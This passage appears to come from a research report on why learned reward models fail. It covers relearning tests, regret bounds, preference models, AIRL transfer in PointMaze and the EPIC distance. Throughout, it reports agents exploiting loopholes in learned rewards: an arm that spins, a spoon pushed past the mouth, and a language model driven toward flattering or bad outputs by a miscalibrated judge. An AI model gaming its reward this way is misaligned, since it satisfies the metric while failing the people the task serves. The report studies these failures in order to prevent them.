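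In the stay-inside grid, the errors came largely from how each network extrapolated, which varied between networks. A shortage of slow or clumsy runs in HalfCheetah would affect every member of an ensemble in much the same way. McKinney and colleagues used a single network for HalfCheetah, so we don't know whether averaging several networks would have helped.

### Frozen rewards in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues had tried relearning five years earlier. They took the reward model from the most successful run in each of nine Atari games, froze it, and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had trained alongside their reward model, although a finished reward might be expected to be easier to learn from than one that keeps changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse because it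 exploited loopholes in the frozen reward.

The team had added these three games because they are so hard to explore. Agents needed recordings of an expert's play to make progress in them, and in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress.

Checking the reward on the first agent's behaviour would not have revealed the loopholes. Ibarz and colleagues found that a reward learned from simulated comparisons matched the true score well when a successfully trained agent played Montezuma's Revenge, but the loopholes lay in behaviour that this agent did not show.

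Relearning can go badly even when the reward isn't learned from comparisons. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the true reward of each step in an expert agent's play. New agents trained on the predicted rewards scored 142 in Breakout and 712 in Seaquest, while agents trained on the true reward scored 360 and 1,746. The Seaquest network relied mostly on the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. The training data came from an agent that already performed well, as in the high-budget HalfCheetah runs.

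### Accurate on held-out comparisons

Researchers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from training. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show how little this test can reveal. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they added varying amounts of noise to an expert policy to produce trajectories of varying quality. A program then compared the trajectories by their true reward. Data was plentiful, with 52,326 comparisons per task. They then trained new agents on the learned rewards.

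| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the agent folded its arm and spun very fast. In the feeding task, almost all the trajectories in the data approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The two measures agree in front of the face, but past the mouth the signed difference becomes negative and keeps falling, so the agent moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and beyond.

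An agent trained on a learned reward can also perform poorly because the training failed, even if the reward was fine. Tien and colleagues ruled this out by scoring both agents with the learned reward. In the reaching task, the spinning agent scored 45.0 and the agent trained on the true reward scored 3.4. Reinforcement learning had successfully optimized the learned reward, so better training would have made the arm spin more.

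The reward model for the reaching task also received joint angles and speeds, which don't affect whether the arm is at the target. Removing them improved the agent drastically but raised the reward model's held-out accuracy only slightly. Across their experiments, Tien and colleagues found no strong link between validation error and the agent's performance, and some reward models with over 99% accuracy still produced bad policies.

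### How a small error allows a large regret

The gap between accuracy and performance has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose an agent can choose among a finite number of trajectories whose true returns R(x) lie between 0 and 1. The data show trajectory x with probability D(x), and the learned reward gives it a return of R̂(x). The average error on the data is

error = Σ D(x) × |R̂(x) − R(x)|

Now suppose the learned return is correct for every trajectory except the worst one, w, which has a true return of 0 but a learned return of 1.01. If w appears once in 10,000 draws from the data, the error is about 0.0001, and the learned reward ranks about 99.98% of random pairs correctly. An agent that maximises the learned return picks w, and its regret is 1, the largest possible. The same construction works for any error above zero, because w can be made rare enough without leaving any trajectory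 out of the data completely.

This does not make accuracy worthless. If the data distribution is fixed first and shows every trajectory with probability at least p, then

regret ≤ error / p

Let b be the best trajectory and c the one the agent picks. The agent picks c because R̂(c) is at least as high as R̂(b), so the regret R(b) − R(c) is at most the error on b plus the error on c. Each of these errors has a weight of at least p in the average error, so their sum is at most the average error divided by p. With such data, the regret therefore goes to zero as the average error does.

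The trouble is that p can be very small. A robot with ten possible actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ action sequences, so if each leads to a different trajectory, p is at most 10⁻²⁰. The guarantee then requires an error smaller than anyone could establish from data.

The construction proves that a bad reward with a small error exists, but it does not show how often training produces one. A neural network does not set the return of each trajectory separately, so what it learns from common trajectories may carry over correctly to rare ones. The agent must also be able to find w, and it may never do so if it optimises weakly or has to stay close to known behaviour.

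Companies that fine-tune language models often impose such a restriction, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, proved a bound for this case:

regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × variance of the reward error on the labelled outputs

Here β sets how hard training pushes for reward relative to the penalty, and the regret includes the penalty. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an output's probability under the optimised model to its probability in the labelled data. It also covers the models on the path between the one trained on the learned reward and the one trained on the true reward. If training makes some output a thousand times more common than in the data, the factor is at least a thousand. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives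 a bound with a similar coefficient, which grows as the policy moves into regions that were rare in the reward model's training data.

Dandapanthula and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical model that produces one bad output in a thousand. Bad outputs have a true reward of −1, and good outputs have a reward of 0. An automated judge scores the good outputs correctly but gives the bad ones +1, so its mean squared error is only 0.004. With β = 10, training on this judge's scores raises the share of bad outputs from 0.1% to about 96%. The penalty does not prevent this, because each unit of extra reward multiplies an output's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

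### Asking about behaviour the agent has not shown

If rare behaviour is the problem, researchers can deliberately ask people about it. Reddy and colleagues did this with ReQueST, a method they used to teach a reward model about a trap that no agent had visited. An agent first explores at random, and ReQueST learns from its experience how episodes start and which state follows each action.

With this model of the environment, the program searches for four kinds of imagined trajectory to show the user:

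- those on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees
- those with the highest predicted reward
- those with the lowest predicted reward
- those least like anything the user has already marked

Searching for high predicted reward tests the reward in much the same way as a relearner does, because an optimiser tends to find any loophole. Here it finds them in imagined behaviour, which the user can mark as worthless before an agent trains on the reward. Searching for low predicted reward adds examples of unsafe states, which a well-behaved agent would seldom provide.

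ReQueST also beat its baselines on an image-based car-racing game and on recognising handwritten digits. In the digit task, the baselines' queries were limited to the digits 5 to 9, while the test used 0 to 4. The comparison somewhat overstates ReQueST's advantage, because Reddy and colleagues had trained its image generator on all ten digits.

How realistic the imagined trajectories should be depends on the environment. In the square with the trap, the method had to be able to ignore the learned dynamics and place the agent anywhere. In the racing game, it worked best when the trajectories followed those dynamics, because unrealistic images of a track are hard to judge. All the users were simulated, and a program can correctly answer a question about a strange image that would puzzle a person. ReQueST also needs a good model of the environment, while Christiano and colleagues' method does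 not. Collecting the data for that model is risky if random exploration is dangerous, although the same model can then be reused for many tasks.

Dandapanthula and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models. Before the final training, they ask experts to label a limited number of outputs and use the labels to correct the judge. They draw these outputs from a distribution that gives extra weight to those that training could make common if the judge is moderately wrong. If the bad outputs in the example above come in 100 equally likely varieties, each of which needs its own label, their theorem implies that even 70,000 labels on typical outputs would, with 95% probability, leave a model that produces bad outputs more than 70% of the time. With their distribution, about 1,500 labels are enough to make bad outputs almost vanish, with the same probability. They tested the method on writing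 clinical notes and on a task about sycophancy, where a model flatters its user. In both, their method reduced the exploitation, while correcting the judge with typical outputs left it in place.

The guarantee assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the judge's, and the team concedes that this is usually impossible to verify. Like ReQueST, the method can only target errors that someone's assumptions or model of the environment allow for.

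### Relearning tests that went better

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ran a relearning test in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* because of McKinney and colleagues' results. Their method learns a correction to a human-written reward from comparisons, each between a trajectory from the current agent and one from a separate reference policy. New agents trained on the repaired rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing.

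The comparisons with a reference policy may be part of the reason, since they keep examples of behaviour the current agent has abandoned in the data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as a sensible one. They concluded that the reference policy's usefulness depends on how much of the environment it covers relative to the agent, not on how well it performs.

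When the agents trained for many more steps than they had during reward learning, the insulin agent's performance deteriorated, while the pandemic agent's improved. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new agent for only as many steps as the repair used. That is sensible if the aim is to reproduce a policy, but a relearning test covers only the amount of optimisation it applied, so a stronger agent could still find flaws in the reward that the test missed.

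Retraining with an inferred reward has also worked well for language models. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the reward behind a fine-tuned language model and uses it to fine-tune the original model again. The second model recovered 96 to 99% of the first one's gains in true reward, and GPT-4 preferred each model's outputs about equally often. This test is easier than the one in HalfCheetah, because both models start from the same pre-trained model and the second never goes through a phase of random behaviour. In simulated control tasks, by contrast, *EvIL* (2024) found that rewards inferred from demonstrations by conventional methods consistently failed to produce optimal agents on retraining, even in the original environment.

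A learned reward can also pass the test and still be wrong. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward model in a small grid where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block, which appears in one of two corners. The network learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible and 0 otherwise. This rule works in that grid because the agent hides the block by standing on it. New agents trained on this reward did as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a version with a goal in both corners. But if the grid also contained an object that removed the goal blocks when touched, an agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object and earn a true return of zero.

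## Judging decisions instead of outcomes: a reward tied to one environment

A learned reward can depend on its training environment even when people answer sensibly, if they compare something other than what the method assumes. Christiano and colleagues' method assumes that people add up the reward inside each clip and tend to pick the larger total. But someone watching a robot cross a building may instead judge whether it is choosing a good route. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the reward model then learns how good each action is in the training environment. This works well there but can fail in an environment where the same action leads somewhere else.

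### Two models of a comparison

A segment's partial return is the sum of the rewards inside it, and the usual Bradley–Terry model predicts choices between two segments from the difference in their partial returns.

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and two clips each show a van taking two steps. In one clip the van drives towards its destination, and in the other it drives directly away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that people are equally likely to pick either clip, although most people would surely pick the first.

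Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare segment regret instead. Let V*(s) be the expected return from state s if the agent acts optimally from there on, and Q*(s, a) the expected return if it first takes action a and then acts optimally. The optimal advantage is

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

It is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. Segment regret adds up the shortfalls, and people tend to pick the segment with less of it:

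segment regret = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)] = −Σ A*(s_t, a_t)

P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + exp(segment regret of x − segment regret of y))

The van that drives towards its destination has a segment regret of 0. Each step away wastes two steps, the step itself and the one that undoes it, so the van that drives away has a segment regret of 4. The model now predicts a 98% chance that the first clip is preferred. Segment regret measures the decisions in a clip and is distinct from test regret.

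The two models also score lucky outcomes differently. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high partial return, but it has positive segment regret because it is a bad decision.

### Which model fits people better

In the 2022 study, participants learned to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid with coins, roadblocks, a destination worth $50 and sheep that cost $50 to hit. Because the researchers had taught participants the reward, they could calculate each model's predictions. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss.

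These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice the person made. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagree, so the difference could be smaller for ordinary clips.

Which model better predicts people's preferences also depends on how researchers ask for them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), showing people each segment's regret or partial return shifted their choices towards the model based on that quantity. Teaching people to calculate either quantity had a similar effect, while rewording the question helped only in some cases. When people trained on the van task then compared clips from a different game, only the training in partial return carried over. Christiano and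 colleagues told people to pick the clip in which better things happen, which sounds like a question about outcomes, but in Enduro people also favoured mere progress towards overtaking.

The regret model also assumes that people know what optimal behaviour looks like and judge the agent against it. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a person who doubts the car's abilities may prefer the long one. In their human study, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences. If people judge this way, the reward model learns the advantage of each action for the driver they imagine, which may differ from A*. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model that requires only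 that people understand how the policy they are evaluating would continue.

### Why the advantage works where it was learned

Under both models, people choose between clips by comparing sums over their steps. Training fits a function g(s, a) whose sums best predict those choices. This function approximates the reward if people compare partial returns, and A* if they compare segment regret. The training procedure is the same in both cases, so a researcher who wrongly assumes partial return will treat A* as a reward without noticing.

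Knox and colleagues proved that, in the training environment, this mistake leaves the optimal policies unchanged. With A* as the reward, an optimal action earns 0 in every state and any other action earns less. No trajectory can therefore total more than 0, and an agent gets 0 only by taking an optimal action at every step. This holds for any discount factor.

Using A* as the reward also makes learning easier. Under the true reward, a van loses 1 whether it takes the correct turn or a wrong one, and the wrong turn lowers its total only later, through a longer trip. A* penalizes the wrong turn immediately. This is potential shaping with Φ = V*, which Ng, Harada and Russell singled out in 1999 as especially helpful. In 100 grid environments, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from an approximate A*, fitted to 100,000 simulated comparisons, than from the true reward.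 Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the usual method performs so well despite its poor model of people.

If g is A*, the agent doesn't need reinforcement learning, because it can take the action with the highest g in each state. Knox and colleagues recommend this simpler use. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) uses the regret model to learn a policy directly from comparisons, so it produces no reward to plan with in a new environment.

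### Small errors and endless loops

A fitted function only approximates A*, and small errors can have large effects. Adding 0.1 to the value of every step raises the sums of two equally long segments by the same amount, so comparing them cannot reveal the error. Suppose the best actions in two neighbouring cells lead back and forth between them, and each has a fitted value of 0.1 instead of 0. An agent that maximises the total can then earn 0.2 per round trip forever without finishing its task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will instead end the episode even where carrying on would be better.

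Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. They compared agents that maximised the total of the fitted values with agents that took the highest-valued action in each state, a choice that is unaffected by adding a constant to all the values. The two kinds of agent performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent would do better, and in the other two both agents were near-optimal.

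Including clips that continue after the episode has ended, with a reward of 0 for the extra steps, brings the best action's value closer to 0 in each state. In the 2022 study with human choices, when such clips were left out, the partial return method scored −12.7 and the regret method scored 0.999, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1. The 2023 team found that even with these clips, an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode often remained, and they could not predict its direction.

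### Swapping two doors

The 2023 experiments used the same environment for learning and testing. The paper mentions transfer only briefly, citing better generalisation under changed dynamics as a reason to learn a reward function instead of an advantage function.

An agent starts in a hall with two doors, and each step gives a reward of −1. Door L leads to room X, one step from the goal, and door R leads to room Y, four steps from the goal. The trip through L has a return of −2, and the trip through R has a return of −5. The optimal values are V*(hall) = −2, V*(X) = −1 and V*(Y) = −4, so A*(hall, L) = 0 and A*(hall, R) = −5 − (−2) = −3.

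Now a builder swaps the doors, so that L leads to Y and R leads to X. The table shows each function's total for the two trips, with V* and A* still taken from the original building.

| Function used as reward | Trip through L | Trip through R | Agent picks | True return | Test regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, −1 per step | −5 | −2 | R | −2 | 0 |
| Old A*(s, a) | 0 | −3 | L | −5 | 3 |
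| −1 + V*(s′) − V*(s) | −3 | 0 | R | −2 | 0 |

In the original building, the last two functions give the same value for every possible step. They differ after the swap because they take different inputs. The old A* takes only the state and the action, so its value for L still reflects where L used to lead. The other function also takes the next state, so its value for L changes when L leads to Y. This function is the true reward with potential shaping, so it has the same optimal policies as the true reward even if the old V* is out of date.

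In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) call the advantage a "heavily entangled" reward because it rates each action by what the optimal policy would do in the training environment. They show more generally that a shaped reward that depends on state and action is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies if the same actions lead to different next states in a new environment. As a remedy, they propose a reward that depends only on the state, which the PointMaze experiments test.

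Adding the next state as an input doesn't guarantee success either. The training clips show the agent going through L to X and through R to Y, but never through L to Y. A neural network that receives the state, the action and the next state could fit these clips using only the door, in which case it would fail like the old A*. Removing the action from the inputs prevents this, because a step from the hall to Y then has the same value whichever door the agent uses.

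### Changes that do no harm

The old A* remains a valid reward as long as every available action leads where it did before. It therefore remains valid from a new starting position, if it is accurate there. It also remains valid when the only change is the removal of some actions, because its values for the remaining actions still equal the true reward plus potential shaping.

For example, suppose the doors are back as they were and the agent can return from X to the hall. This step has an advantage of −1 + (−2) − (−1) = −2. If the step from X to the goal is then removed, going through R totals −3 under the old A*, while going through L, returning and then taking R totals 0 − 2 − 3 = −5. Treating A* as a reward is a mistake in theory, but here it leads the agent to correctly plan to go through R. An agent that used A* as intended, by taking the action with the highest A* in each state, would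 go through L, return to the hall and repeat this forever.

However, a wall between X and the goal can make the agent fail if it can still try to walk forward. The old A* gives that action a value of 0 because it used to reach the goal. The agent can now go through L and push against the wall forever for a total of 0, which is more than the −3 for going through R. Under the true reward, each push gets −1.

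### Would a better preference model solve the problem?

One remedy is to fit the regret model properly, by searching for a reward whose own optimal advantages predict people's choices. Knox and colleagues built an algorithm that does this in 2022. It is a form of reward inference because it must estimate optimal behaviour in the environment for each candidate reward. They proved that unlimited comparisons based on segment regret are enough to identify a reward with the right optimal policies, while unlimited comparisons based on partial return are not always enough.

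But this guarantee covers only the environment where people made the comparisons. In the original building, a reward of −1 per step and a reward equal to A* have the same optimal advantages. Every segment therefore has the same regret under both, so no number of these comparisons could distinguish between them. Yet the two rewards lead to different choices after the swap. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves similar limits for a wide class of models of behaviour.

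People who compared partial returns would provide the missing evidence, because they would be indifferent between a step from the hall to X and a step from the hall to Y. Both steps have a reward of −1, and A* does not fit that indifference. Comparing whole trips from the same starting point would not help, because the two trips' returns differ by 3 under both rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used whole trajectories in their simulated work on repairing rewards because partial return poorly predicts human choices between short segments.

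Restricting the form of the reward can also help. The rewards in the 2022 study were weighted sums of six features, such as coins and roadblocks, so they could not assign a separate value to every action in every cell. When the team tested rewards learned from the human comparisons on 100 other layouts, the regret method did better for some amounts of data, but the overall differences were not statistically significant. For rewards this simple, the choice of preference model may matter little for transfer. We can't infer from this test how a neural network that could represent A* would have done.

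Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, separate the reward from the person's expectations by learning two functions at once. They score a segment as

Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_end)

where V is whatever the person expects to happen after the segment, even if the person is wrong. In one simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid, but one believed it could walk through a wall and come out on the other side. The method recovered the same reward from both, although it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of short segments for a fairly accurate estimate. An agent in a new environment could then keep r and discard V.

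This separation depends on people ignoring how good a segment's starting position was. If they choose by segment regret, they take it into account, and r = A* with V = 0 fits their choices perfectly. The method would then return the old A*, and its agent would still go through the wrong door after the swap.

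## PointMaze: moving a wall after the reward is learned

PointMaze, a simulated maze that Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, resembles the example of the two swapped doors. A point has to get past a wall to reach a goal. In training, the way around the wall is on the left. In the test, the wall has moved and the way around is on the right, so an agent that repeats its old route runs into the wall. The goal and the true reward stay the same. To test a learned reward, researchers freeze it, train a new agent on it in the test maze, and score that agent by the true reward.

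Fu and colleagues used the maze to test a method for inferring rewards from demonstrations, and reported that the rewards transferred. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the test in 2020, rewards from the same method failed, while a reward learned from comparisons of clips worked in both mazes. The different results have as much to do with the training data and how success was measured as with the two approaches.

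### How adversarial inverse reinforcement learning works

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) infers a reward from demonstrations without solving a planning problem for each candidate reward. It trains a policy alongside a discriminator, a network that estimates whether a step came from the expert or the policy. The policy acts in the environment, and the discriminator trains on the resulting steps and the expert's. The policy then trains on a reward that is higher for steps the discriminator attributes to the expert. These stages repeat until the discriminator can no longer tell the policy's steps from the expert's.

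The discriminator has a special form. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and let f be a function that the discriminator learns. The estimated probability that a step came from the expert is

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s))

and the policy's reward for the step is

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a, s′) − log π(a | s)

Suppose the policy takes an action 20% of the time and exp f is 0.6. Then D is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.1, so the policy learns to take the action more often. Once it takes it 60% of the time, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0. If training converges, the policy takes every action as often as the expert does, and f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities.

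This creates the problem from the previous section. AIRL assumes an expert who mostly takes good actions but sometimes takes worse ones. For such an expert, the log probability of an action is its advantage, so a discriminator that can learn any function of state and action recovers the advantage. In the maze, the advantage favours the route on the left.

### Separating the reward from the route

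Fu and colleagues' remedy is to split f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The first network, g, receives only the current state, so its output cannot depend on whether the agent turns left. The other two terms have the form of potential shaping, with h as the potential. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward r depends only on the state, successful training makes g equal to r plus a constant and h equal to the optimal value V* plus a constant. The three terms still add up to the advantage, because r(s) + γV*(s′) − V*(s) = A*(s, a). But the information about which route is good is now in h, so the researcher can discard h and keep g for the new maze.

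Fu and colleagues call a learned reward "disentangled" for a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under each one. They proved that a learned reward that depends only on the state is disentangled for all possible dynamics if it produces the optimal policy in training, the true reward also depends only on the state, and the training environment meets a condition they call decomposability.

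A chessboard example shows why the theorem needs that condition. The agent must move to a neighbouring square at every step, and rewards are not discounted. Adding 1 to the reward on black squares and subtracting 1 on white squares does not change which behaviour is best, because the colours always alternate. An algorithm therefore cannot tell the altered reward from the true one using demonstrations on this board, even though both are state-only. If a new environment lets the agent stand still, the altered reward will make it stay on a black square to keep collecting the extra 1.

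Decomposability rules out this ambiguity. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, and decomposability requires chains of these links to connect all states. On the chessboard, the links join only squares of the same colour. Letting the agent stand still during training would link neighbouring squares and remove the ambiguity. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) replaces decomposability with a condition on the rank of a matrix. Conditions of this kind matter more when the demonstrations come from several environments.

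The requirement that the true reward depend only on the state is harder to meet in practice. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) point out in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rewards for walking robots usually include a penalty for large actions, which a state-only reward cannot express.

### The first transfer results

Fu and colleagues first tried AIRL in small random environments with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, and its agents were optimal after the researchers replaced the dynamics. The state-action version recovered a shaped advantage, and its agents did only slightly better than random ones under the new dynamics.

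State-only AIRL was the only method that consistently produced agents that reached the goal after the wall moved. The state-action rewards encouraged agents to take the old, blocked route. Returns in this maze are negative, so scores closer to zero are better. A policy copied unchanged from the training maze scored −29.9, and new agents trained on rewards from an older adversarial method scored about −41. Qureshi and colleagues later ran AIRL on the same kind of maze and found a similar pattern, where the state-only reward scored −8.07 and the state-action reward scored −19.28.

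The other transfer test changed the agent's body. A four-legged robot learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the state-only reward, a new agent learned to turn around and crawl forward on its hind legs, while every other method failed to move the robot forward. The crawling agent had a return of 130, less than half the 316 achieved by an agent trained on the true reward.

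### The re-test with comparisons

Gleave and colleagues tested four learned rewards in PointMaze. Two came from AIRL, one from comparisons of clips, and one from regression, which fits a network to the true reward of individual steps. For each reward, they trained nine new agents in each maze. The table also gives the return of the policy that AIRL trained alongside each of its rewards.

| Reward | AIRL's own policy, training maze | New agents, training maze | New agents, test maze |
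|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The comparison-based reward transferred, but the two AIRL rewards, which were inferred from demonstrations, did not. The moved wall cannot be the main reason they failed, because both had already failed in the training maze, and the state-only reward did slightly better after the wall moved. This is a failure of relearning, like the one in HalfCheetah. Testing only in the second maze would have made it look like a failure of transfer.

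The advantage also does not explain why the state-action reward failed to train good agents in the first maze, because the exact advantage is a valid reward in the environment where it was learned. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards are reasonable for the steps that AIRL's own policy takes but not for the different steps taken by an agent trained from scratch.

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, suggest that the discriminator forgets during training. Early on, it learns to separate the expert from an unskilled policy. Later, it compares the expert only with a skilled policy and, like many neural networks, gradually forgets the earlier distinction. By the end, it can give useful rewards to an agent nearly as good as the expert but misleading ones to a beginner. Luo and colleagues therefore build the reward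 from discriminators saved throughout training. They also limit how much information about the next state the reward network's input contains, so that the reward can depend on actions without encoding the dynamics. In four simulated robot tasks with changed dynamics, their rewards were more consistent with the true reward than those of other adversarial methods, and agents trained on them had higher returns.

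### What each method had to learn from

The appendix to Gleave and colleagues' paper describes how the methods' training data differed. AIRL received 100,000 steps from an expert, the best of nine agents trained on the true reward. An expert goes around the wall and then stays near the goal, so its steps cover very little of the maze. AIRL also trained on steps from its own policy as that policy learned, but the discriminator could forget those. Because AIRL's results vary a lot between runs, the researchers trained it five times and kept the run with the highest true return, which gave AIRL an advantage over the other methods.

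The comparisons came from a program that knew the true reward. The reward model trained on 5 million steps, split into about a million five-step clips, whereas Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for each of their robot tasks. Each batch of clips was a fresh sample from a fixed distribution. The appendix lists three such distributions for this maze (the movements of a random policy, those of the expert, and a mixture of the two) but does not specify which one supplied the clips. Under all three, the clips did not come from an agent whose behaviour narrowed as it improved, so this version of the method avoided one of the main causes of local rewards.

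Having a program compare the clips removed another possible cause of failure. A person watching the training maze might prefer clips in which the point heads for the gap, and a reward model fitted to those choices would depend on where the wall is, as an advantage function does. The program adds up true rewards, so it does not have this preference. The true reward is the same wherever the wall is, so a model that fits it closely over the whole floor should work in either maze.

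The re-test shows that many comparisons of varied clips, labelled using the true reward, can produce a reward that transfers to a new layout. It does not show that comparisons beat demonstrations in general, and Gleave and colleagues say they meant to evaluate ways of measuring rewards, not ways of learning them. AIRL also returns a single reward without the posterior that reward inference is supposed to add, which an agent could have used to recognize unfamiliar parts of the maze.

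### Where test regret misleads

Test regret compares optimal policies, but nobody can compute these in a maze with continuous movement, so researchers train agents and treat them as optimal. In the table, the comparison-based reward has an estimated regret of −6.59 − (−5.04) = −1.55 in the test maze, although regret cannot be negative by definition. The 95% confidence intervals for the two returns do not overlap, so luck in the training runs is an unlikely explanation. The agents trained on the true reward must have fallen short of the best policy. If the agents trained on the comparison-based reward were treated as optimal instead, the true reward would have a regret of 1.55.

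A poor score can also come from the optimiser, the algorithm that trains the new agent. Zhang and colleagues tested AIRL with two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. PPO learns only from what the current policy does, while SAC also reuses older experience. They used each algorithm both to learn the reward and to train the new agent, and added two mazes with more complicated walls. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. Rewards learned with PPO came close to the true reward in every test when SAC trained the new agent, but scored worse in the harder mazes when PPO trained it. The learned reward was equally good in both cases, so the optimiser caused the difference. A companion paper, *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reports the same weakness in rewards learned with SAC.

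Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm, rather than AIRL itself, causes poor transfer. This probably doesn't explain Gleave and colleagues' result, because they used PPO for both stages. That combination did well in Zhang and colleagues' tests in the original maze, and PPO trained good agents on the comparison-based reward. It seems more likely that AIRL can learn a transferable reward in this maze, but not reliably, and that one can't tell from its own policy's score whether it has.

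A good score in one environment also doesn't guarantee that a learned reward will work in another. Gleave and colleagues give the example of two rewards, Path and Cliff, in a 3-by-3 grid. If the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, the two rewards have the same optimal policy, so a regret test would find no difference between them, no matter how many agents the researchers train. On a slippery floor, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour along the top row, where it loses 1 in reward but avoids the risk of sliding into a cell worth −4. The best policy for Path does not take this detour.

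PointMaze has the same limitation, because its test version changes only one wall. Suppose the true reward included a heavy penalty for entering one corner of the floor, and the learned reward left it out. If neither route passes through that corner, the learned reward would do well in both mazes and fail only in a third maze where the shortest route crosses the corner. Averaging over more test environments makes such gaps less likely, but still covers only the kinds of change the researchers thought to include.

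### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues propose a measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), that compares a learned reward directly with the true one, without training an agent. EPIC is unaffected by harmless differences in scale and potential shaping.

The calculation starts with a coverage distribution, a collection of steps (s, a, s′) on which to compare the rewards. These might come from a random policy, an expert, or both. The next stage removes any shaping. Let S and S′ be two states drawn independently from the states in the collection, and let A be an action drawn from its actions. EPIC replaces each reward R with

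C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is the average over the random draws. If shaping has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term, the average of γR(s′, A, S′) contains −γΦ(s′) and the average of −R(s, A, S′) contains +Φ(s), so both additions cancel. The terms that remain in Φ are averages over random states, and they cancel as well.

Finally, EPIC calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over the steps in the collection. The distance is

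EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Rewards that differ only by scale and shaping have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and exactly opposite ones a distance of 1.

The agent from the start of the report values states A, B and C at 10, 0 and 6, when the true values are 10, 6 and 0. If the reward depends only on the state where a step ends, the adjustment subtracts the average, 5.33. The true values become 4.67, 0.67 and −5.33, and the learned values become 4.67, −5.33 and 0.67. With equal coverage of the three states, the correlation is 0.29 and the distance is 0.60. The agent's regret was 0 as long as it could reach A, but the distance reveals the error even if nobody thinks to close off A.

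The measure is also fast. In a simple task where a point moves along a line, an approximate version compared 25 pairs of rewards in 17 seconds, whereas training agents on the rewards would have taken over four hours.

### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that EPIC distance limits regret. For environments with finitely many states and actions,

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖₂ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

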